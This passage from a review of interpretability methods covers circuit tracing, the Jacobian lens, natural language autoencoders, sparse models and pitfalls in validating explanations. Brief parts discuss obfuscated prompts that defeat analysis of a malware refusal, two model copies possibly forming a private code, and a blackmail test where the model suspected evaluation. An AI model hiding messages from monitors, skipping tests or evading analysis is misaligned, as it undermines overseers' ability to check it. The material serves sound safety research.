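Other graphs showed that the model uses some parts for several purposes. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used largely the same features for the idea of an opposite, plus separate ones for the language of the answer. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt produced a synonym in the right language each time. But the swap worked only when the replacement features were about six times as strong as in the original prompt.

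Another graph suggests one way that models make things up. Claude has features that represent being unable to answer a question, which are active by default. Famous names such as Michael Jordan suppress them, but an invented name such as Michael Batkin does not. In one case the model credited a real researcher with a paper they hadn't written, apparently because the name was familiar enough to suppress these features even though the model didn't know the researcher's work.

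### Where circuit tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A quarter is still impressive for a commercial model, because the alternative was often to guess a mechanism and test it. But the estimate is informal, and the researchers chose the prompts.

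Attention causes many of the failures. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at the word "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word after it. The attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction. It doesn't explain why the head attended to that word, because the method takes the attention pattern as given. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt without showing how the model recognised the right option.

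Unusual text causes another kind of failure. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't find out why the model had refused. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because attackers deliberately write prompts unlike ordinary text.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can help explain the model's output. For example, a model may make something up because its "can't answer" feature is off. Ameisen and colleagues found that mechanism by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, which requires some idea of what to look for.

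### Reading an activation as a list of words

An older technique, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the model's final state into token scores. It works well in late layers but poorly in early ones, partly because a concept's direction can change from layer to layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for this change, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

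A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers use backpropagation to calculate how small changes at layer l affect the final residual stream, at the same position and at later ones. They average these tables over positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer, J. The lens then computes:

token scores = U × normalise(J × h)

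Here h is the activation, and U is the matrix the model uses to score tokens. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" in the first of two numbers, while the final layer stores it in the second. The activation (2, 0) contains "spider", but the logit lens misses it because it scores "spider" by the second number, which is 0. If raising the first number by 1 raises the final second number by 0.8 on average, J turns (2, 0) into (0, 1.6), and "spider" gets a high score.

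The averaging is meant to find what an activation tends to make the model output across many contexts, rather than in just one. Neuronpedia's interactive introduction, *Jacobian lens*, illustrates such hidden content with a Qwen model that is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing any reasoning, so the intermediate step, "spider", never appears in the text.

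Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was near the top of the lens's list just before Claude answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, Claude answered "Rugby". They also told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but partway through it the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

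The lens captures a small part of each activation. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from a few lens directions, typically no more than 25, and these never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation. But that part matters a great deal for what the model can report. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into the part the lens captures and the rest, then repeated the swapping experiment with each. Swapping the captured part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the rest.

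Much of what a model uses therefore doesn't appear in the lens. In one test, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and correctly predicted "unacceptable". The word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when Claude was asked for the part of speech. Claude used the grammar whether or not it was asked about it, so a concept's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

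The lens is also limited to single-token labels, while many important ideas need several words. Its output in roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of this noise to positions that distort the average. Their preliminary J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

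Even with better averaging, the lens won't explain how the model reached those steps. As *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out, the method finds variables rather than algorithms. Seeing "nine" and then "seven" strongly suggests that the model squared 3 and subtracted 2, but it doesn't show how the model did either calculation.

### Describing an activation in sentences

The output of a sparse autoencoder or a circuit tracer takes training to interpret. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, the company concedes that these tools "don't speak for themselves". A natural language autoencoder produces ordinary prose instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study:

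1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because backpropagation can't pass through a choice of words. Starting with plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so the team first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of what a model might be considering at the end of a passage. They measure success by the share of variation that the reconstruction explains:

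share explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

After the practice on summaries, this was about 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The team tried the "grab it" couplet on Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than the one in the circuit-tracing study. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" in the description, ran the reconstructor on both versions, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, but it shows that the description captured something the model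 used to write the next line.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Training checks whether the rebuilt activation matches the original, but not whether the description is true. Two descriptions that lead the reconstructor to the same activation get the same reward, even if one is false. If an activation records that a text is about Korean history but not which sources it cites, "This text is about Korean history" and "This text cites a famous Korean chronicle" might work equally well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed this kind of mistake in a description that named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that one.

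The two copies could also develop a private code, in which words carry information unrelated to their ordinary meaning. In some early runs without the practice on summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions got better. The finished versions show little sign of a code. Rewording a description, reordering its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, when it should have become much worse if the description relied on a code.

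The verbaliser is also a language model and can make its own inferences. If an activation contains clues that a user is a doctor, the verbaliser might infer that the user is a doctor even if the original model never did. A sparse autoencoder is less prone to this mistake because its encoder only performs a multiplication, an addition and a threshold.

The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly level during training, while reconstruction improved considerably. On average, deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for general themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs over several tokens. This is sensible advice, but they could test it only on claims about the text, which anyone can check. Auditors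 most want to rely on claims about a model's unstated suspicions or intentions, which are harder to check.

### Training a model to be readable

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to interpret, rather than only analysing it after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with ordinary matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

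The models were trained on Python code. The team tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it when everything else was fixed at its average activation. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

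One task was to close a quotation with the correct mark, single or double. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it makes the matching mark more likely. This account includes the attention step that circuit tracing leaves out, and every connection in it is an actual model weight.

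Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both, but in 20 tokens they give 0.1, so it wrongly closes just one. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same kind of mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

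The circuits get messier as the tasks get harder. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without already knowing the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

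A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as an ordinary model of the same ability. With the number of parameters fixed, making a model sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting text. Bigger models improve this trade-off, but the team couldn't keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team thinks weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

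They hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and use them to learn what sorts of circuit to look for in stronger systems. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in one of these sparse models and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The same approach had a weaker effect on a second task. Bridges may be the more practical use of the method, since a readable model of one narrow behaviour could be affordable even though a readable chatbot isn't.

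### From one token to a long task

Most of these successes explain a single token or a very narrow task, whereas AI agents may read files, write code and send messages over many thousands of tokens. An attribution graph explains one token, and Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can usually get the overall picture from it within one or two hours, when the method works. At one hour per token, analysing a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about six months of full-time work.

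Natural language autoencoders are quicker to read but take a lot of compute to run, because they generate about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. The Jacobian lens needs far less compute, little more than a matrix multiplication per layer. But with 25 layers, it would produce 2.5 million lists of words for a 100,000-token transcript.

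Other AI models can search and summarise this output, so the amount of reading may not remain the main obstacle. Connecting what happens at distant points is harder. The plan for "rabbit" had to last only one line, but an agent might decide early to skip a test and act on that decision hours later, after rereading its notes. The connection would run through text it had written and through attention, which circuit tracing takes as given. Explaining each token separately could miss this connection.

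Investigators can also examine only the moments that seem important, but they may choose the wrong ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude's replies in a blackmail test and checked whether descriptions of those tokens suggested that the model suspected a test. They found suspicion less often in the descriptions than in the replies themselves. The written suspicions took up only a small part of replies thousands of tokens long, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention them.

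## How can an explanation of a model be shown to be correct?

An explanation can look right even if it has little to do with the model. Researchers learned this from saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. When a classifier recognises a bird, most people will believe a map that highlights the bird, even though a program that only traces outlines would highlight it too, without using the classifier.

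### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A saliency map that explains how the trained network recognises birds should change, because a random network can't recognise them. The simplest maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would change the class score (the gradient), did change. Maps from a popular variant called Guided BackProp, which discards negative values during the backward calculation, hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they looked a lot like the output of an edge detector.

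Other methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, which can mislead the eye. Take four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1:

trained network: gradient (3, −2, 4, −1), map (0, 0, 4, −1)

random network: gradient (−1, 5, −2, 3), map (0, 0, −2, 3)

Both maps highlight the last two pixels, because a black pixel always gets a value of zero, and the maps differ only in the signs and sizes of their values. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect in real maps, where the bird's outline was still visible after they randomised several layers.

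Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method may fail this test because of the images used, even if it can help show what a network has learned. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map and a random network's map could both highlight it. They built tasks where the right answer was clearer. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it does depend on the weights, at least on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

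Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described when each feature was active, and each description was scored by how well it helped a language model identify the tokens that activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models.

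This can happen because, even in a random network, the token "Paris" starts from the same list of numbers each time, and a feature that responds only to "Paris" is easy to describe. Multiplying by random weights doesn't destroy this structure. If an activation is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, then Wx = (WD)z is a sum of the same features in new directions. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random list of numbers, the scores fell to near chance.

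Features from random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The average description score didn't reflect this difference, so the result doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless.

### Random and unstable dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact but made part of the autoencoder random. These partly random autoencoders scored nearly the same as fully trained ones on several standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe their features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits.

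One of the handicaps is milder than it sounds, because the version with it can still learn a good deal. It lets each feature's direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to the start. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the main model studied typically overlap by only about 0.02.

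The other experiment is harder to dismiss because it used artificial activations made from known directions. There were 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of four autoencoder designs explained around two thirds of the variation but found almost none of the true directions, while the fourth found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained 71 per cent of the variation, but the best design found only 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. These features are more crowded than the ones autoencoders usually look for in language models, so real recovery rates may be better, but explaining most of the variation clearly doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features.

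Another reason for doubt is that retraining a dictionary can change its features, as Korznikov and colleagues note, citing a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose. Either the dictionaries miss the model's real features, as in the artificial test, or there are several equally good ways to divide up the same activations. One dictionary might have separate features for "French" and "legal", while another has a single feature for "French law". Keeping only the features that reappear in every dictionary would remove some that arose by chance, but it would probably also favour common concepts over rare ones, and the rare ones may matter more for safety.

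### What a successful probe shows

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. Suppose a probe reads a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the model's activations. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. No rule of grammar connects the words with these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

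| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe is barely more accurate on grammar and much better at memorising, so its high score tells us less about the model.

A control should test for the specific shortcut a probe could be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a problem. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes beat this control. Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing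 method that looked the least selective on a control task, although other evidence suggested it was the most selective.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence implies another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did about as well on models trained with both tenses. Much of the information came from the word representations the models started with, and accuracy dropped to between 60 and 63 per cent when these were random.

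Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing information about that property from the model and measuring how its predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to detect a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could detect the property. Before deletion, a probe could tell where phrases begin with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Deleting this information barely changed the accuracy of BERT's word predictions, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Deleting information about broad parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7 per cent.

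The comparison with random directions is essential because deleting a property can do a lot of unrelated damage to the model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats such tests with less damaging methods. For one property, the original method cut accuracy on hidden words from 57 to 17 per cent, but deleting random directions cut it further, to 9 per cent. With LEACE, random deletion left accuracy at 56.5 per cent, while deleting the property lowered it to 48.2 per cent. The model seems to use the property, but much less than one would infer from the original results.

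### Removing, swapping and adding

Deleting directions is one kind of ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes three common ways to ablate part of a network: replace its activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on a different input.

The choice of replacement value can change the result. Suppose a neuron is always at 5, and later layers rely on that constant. Setting it to zero breaks the model, even though the neuron carries no information about the input, while setting it to its average changes nothing. But if another neuron is always either 1 or −1, its average may be 0, a value the later layers have never received. Using the neuron's value from another input avoids this particular problem.

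Swapping values between inputs is also called activation patching. Cirillo and colleagues illustrate it with a network that classifies sounds. They ran the network on a recording of rain, but replaced the first MLP's output with its output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Swapping the output of the second or third MLP also changed the answer. This shows that enough information about the sound passes through each of these MLPs to determine the answer, but it doesn't show what any of them computes. A test of a more specific claim should use two inputs that differ in only one respect, as with Dallas and Oakland.

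Steering experiments need a further check, like the one in the blackmail study, because adding a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour fail. A set of parts is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when an investigator removes or replaces everything else. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example in which parts A and B send signals to C, and C determines the answer. A and B are both on for a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and both off for a corrupted prompt, which it answers incorrectly.

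| Intervention | C needs both A and B | C needs either A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch A off on the clean prompt | Answer becomes wrong | Answer stays right |
| Switch A on in the corrupted prompt | Answer stays wrong | Answer becomes right |

Suppose components A and B both send signals to C. If C needs both signals, A is necessary but not sufficient to activate it. If C needs only one, A is sufficient but not necessary. An investigator who only switched A on, or only switched it off, would overlook A in one of these circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) likewise links the direction of patching to whether it tests necessity or sufficiency.

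Switching on one part restores a single signal while the rest of the network is still running, which doesn't show that a whole circuit can work alone. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) tests this in a model of proteins by switching off everything except the proposed circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effects hold on new examples.

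### Backups and unnatural activations

Some networks have backup parts that take over when the usual ones fail. Suppose the main part has activation A, and a backup adds whatever is missing:

output = A + max(0, 1 − A)

In normal use A is 1 and the backup contributes nothing. If an investigator sets A to 0, the backup contributes 1 and the output doesn't change. Removing only the backup also has no effect, so both parts look unimportant, although A normally produces the entire output. Removing both would reveal the mechanism, but a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and there may be more than one backup.

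An intervention can also create activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example in which all the natural activations are pairs of numbers within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. In experiments, they found that several common methods, including swapping parts of activations, adding average differences and replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, produce activations unlike the natural ones.

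This does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. But suppose a later neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). Inside the circle, x₁ + x₂ is at most about 1.41, so the neuron is always off. At (1, 1), its activation is 0.5. If that activation pushes the model towards the expected answer, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that the model never uses.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways like this in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed off on all the test prompts, so the models' answers didn't change. Liu and Chen then tried several interventions, including distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the answer as predicted when its value is swapped between prompts. When the planted pathways involved visibly unusual neuron activity, 81 to 100 per cent of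 this method's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" depended mainly on those pathways. This can happen because a search that rewards only the right answer doesn't favour the model's normal route to it.

On the same task, two common measures of how far the altered activation was from natural ones did worse than chance at picking out the false successes. Liu and Chen's own test instead forces each later neuron back into its natural range and measures how much of the decision disappears. In the example above, the hidden neuron would return to 0. When the pathways drove neurons outside their natural ranges, this test ranked a false success above a genuine one 82 to 100 per cent of the time. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

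False successes may be uncommon in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent when Liu and Chen ran a search on subject-verb agreement that excluded the direction that normally matters. Few researchers would exclude that direction on purpose, but one who searched in the wrong place could get a similar result by accident.

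### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Suppose that a test has none of these faults. More than one explanation could still pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to do this, such as:

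(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

Both formulas give the right answer for every input, but their intermediate steps differ. When x and y are both true, both brackets in the upper formula are true and both in the lower formula are false.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, they could assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons in about 536 ways that fitted the neurons' activations, which gave 45,543 explanations in all. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping values had exactly the effects each algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

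As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond four gates brought no noticeable further reduction. Language models learn far more tasks, which might limit the number of explanations, but they also have far more parts, and nobody can count the possible explanations.

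Some of this ambiguity comes from weak tests. Suppose a network adds two copies of the same signal and checks whether the total is above 0.5. Either copy is enough on its own, so a circuit with only one copy passes, even though the network uses both and a good explanation should include both. The count also treats two circuits that differ by a single connection as different explanations. However, the swapping test, which is the stricter of the two, also failed to single out one algorithm.

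### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit that works is enough to identify the correct explanation, since several circuits can be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a very different explanation. Finding the smallest circuit is also hard, because a network with 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, about 10³⁰, which is too many to try.

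Méloux and colleagues cite 2024 work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational hardness of such searches. Hardness results of this kind are usually about the worst case. They mean that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method can find the smallest circuit in every possible network. A particular trained network could be much easier to search, and a small circuit might be good enough even if it isn't the smallest.

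A simple alternative is to remove parts one at a time, restoring any part whose removal does harm on a fixed set of prompts. This takes at most about half a million tests for 1,000 parts, but it can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose that part A works alone, and that parts B and C work together without A. If the investigator removes A first, B and C both become necessary, and the search ends with two parts instead of one.

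### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Scientists often accept several descriptions of the same thing. A neuroscientist can describe a reflex by its purpose, its steps or its cells, and all three accounts can be true. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics look very different but make the same predictions. Part of the argument over modular addition is likewise between descriptions that can all be true.

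This defence is reasonable for explanations at different levels, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level with the same purpose. If one explanation assigns a neuron to OR and another assigns it to AND, calling them different perspectives doesn't settle which is right.

A more practical reply is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search in this way in 2024, after Makelov and colleagues had shown that such methods can work through dormant pathways. A dormant pathway may be enough for someone who only wants to change an answer, but it won't help someone monitor the model, because it is inactive in ordinary use.

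When two explanations predict different things, researchers can design another experiment to test between them. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify every part it leaves out. In the example of the two copies of a signal, these standards would reject both circuits, because each mentions only one copy. The standards would be extremely hard to meet for a large language model.

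### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a model whose mechanism they already know. Some write a program and translate it into a transformer's weights, while others train a network to contain a chosen circuit. Liu and Chen's planted pathways are closer to real use because ordinary training produced the rest of each model, but they test only whether a particular kind of flaw makes a method give wrong results. Success on any of these models is encouraging, though a mechanism people designed may be tidier than one training produced.

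Ordinary models usually have no known correct explanation to test against, so benchmarks on them measure other properties. SAEBench, which Korznikov and colleagues used, measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations and whether single features match known concepts, among other things. Partly random autoencoders scored about the same as fully trained ones, which suggests that a high score on such tests is weak evidence unless it is compared with a random baseline. Benchmarks could routinely include one, which would require training a few more autoencoders.

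Barez and colleagues propose a common framework that evaluates claims about a model's mechanisms along five dimensions instead of by one score. This should make it harder for a method to succeed only because one test is weak. But it can't make up for a weakness that the tests share. For example, an explanation could pass ablation, swapping and a random baseline on the same narrow set of prompts and still be wrong about other prompts.

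## Can explanations predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers build an explanation from the inputs they have, but they often need it for inputs nobody has tried. Like models, explanations can be underspecified, because two explanations can give the same predictions on every familiar input and different predictions on a new one.

### One neuron, three meanings

Researchers often try to work out what a neuron does by running a large collection of text through the model and reading the sentences that activate the neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with several collections and got a different answer from each. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out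 of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have written a clear description that failed on the other two.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators read the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, and both found a common theme in 80 per cent of these sets, compared with 14 per cent of sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different themes across four collections of sentences. Random directions in activation space produced themes about as often as neurons did (82 per cent), so a clear theme is not evidence that a neuron has a special role.

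The reason is partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region. Suppose each sentence is a point with two coordinates, and the neuron's activation is the first of them:

questions about songs: (5, 10)

other questions: (1, 10)

sentences with dates: (5, 0)

other Wikipedia sentences: (1, 0)

Songs and dates both give an activation of 5, although the two groups are far apart. Each group is just at the edge of its own collection.

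The "neurons" in this study were entries in the last layer's output, so the figures may not carry over to the hidden units inside MLPs that researchers study today. The advice to test a description on more than one collection applies to both kinds of neuron.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

The same thing can happen when researchers simplify a whole model. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes transformers trained on balanced brackets and on completing computer code. The researchers simplified the models' internal representations, for example by grouping similar activations or keeping only the main directions of variation. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar data than on new kinds of example.

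A model with two internal numbers shows how this can happen:

output = x₁ + x₂

Suppose that on familiar inputs x₁ ranges from −5 to 5 and x₂ only from −0.01 to 0.01. Dropping x₂ then changes the output by at most 0.01, so the simplified model looks accurate. But if x₂ is 3 on a new kind of input, the simplified model is wrong by 3.

In some tests the original model handled the new data correctly and the simplified one failed. In others the simplified model did better. This would happen if x₂ were left over from memorised examples and pushed the original towards wrong answers. The simplified model is just as poor an explanation in the second case, because someone relying on it would expect the original to succeed on inputs where the original fails.

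*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing explanations on new inputs where the proposed mechanism should still work but rival shortcuts should not. The sentences that swap the doctor and the lawyer are such a test, because grammar still gives the right answer and word overlap doesn't. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues likewise recommend comparing each explanation with explicit alternatives and reporting uncertainty. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.) Méloux and colleagues link explanations' poor generalisation to a lack of identifiability, meaning that the data can't determine which explanation is right.

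### Forecasting a rule from attention patterns

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran such a test on 270 small transformers. The models learned to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid, and two rules fitted the training data:

- Equal count: a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Nesting: the numbers must match, and at no point may there have been more closing brackets than opening ones.

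Every training string either satisfied both rules, like "(())", or broke both, like "(()(", so either rule could give perfect accuracy in training. The new strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model that counts brackets accepts these strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them.

The models differed in depth, number of attention heads, weight decay, starting weights and the order of the data. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 models accepted every one, 28 rejected at least nine in ten, and the rest fell in between.

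Li and colleagues tried to forecast this behaviour from familiar strings alone. They looked at where each head attended when the model reached the end of a string. Take "())((", which fails both rules, and subtract the closing brackets from the opening ones at each position:

1, 0, −1, 0, 1

The total is negative only at the third position, where the nesting goes wrong. Some heads gave positions with a negative total either more attention than all the other positions or less than all of them. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

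The researchers then predicted that any model with a hierarchical head would reject most of the new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head did. About a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head, so the prediction missed them.

In Li and colleagues' tests, looking inside the models gave better predictions than a simpler method only when the models differed from those seen before. The simpler method used a model's depth, number of heads and weight decay. Each method was scored by how often it ranked a randomly chosen model that followed the nesting rule above one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On models held out at random, the simpler method scored 0.95 and the hierarchical heads scored 0.85. When the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the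 rest, the simpler method scored 0.54 and the heads scored 0.73.

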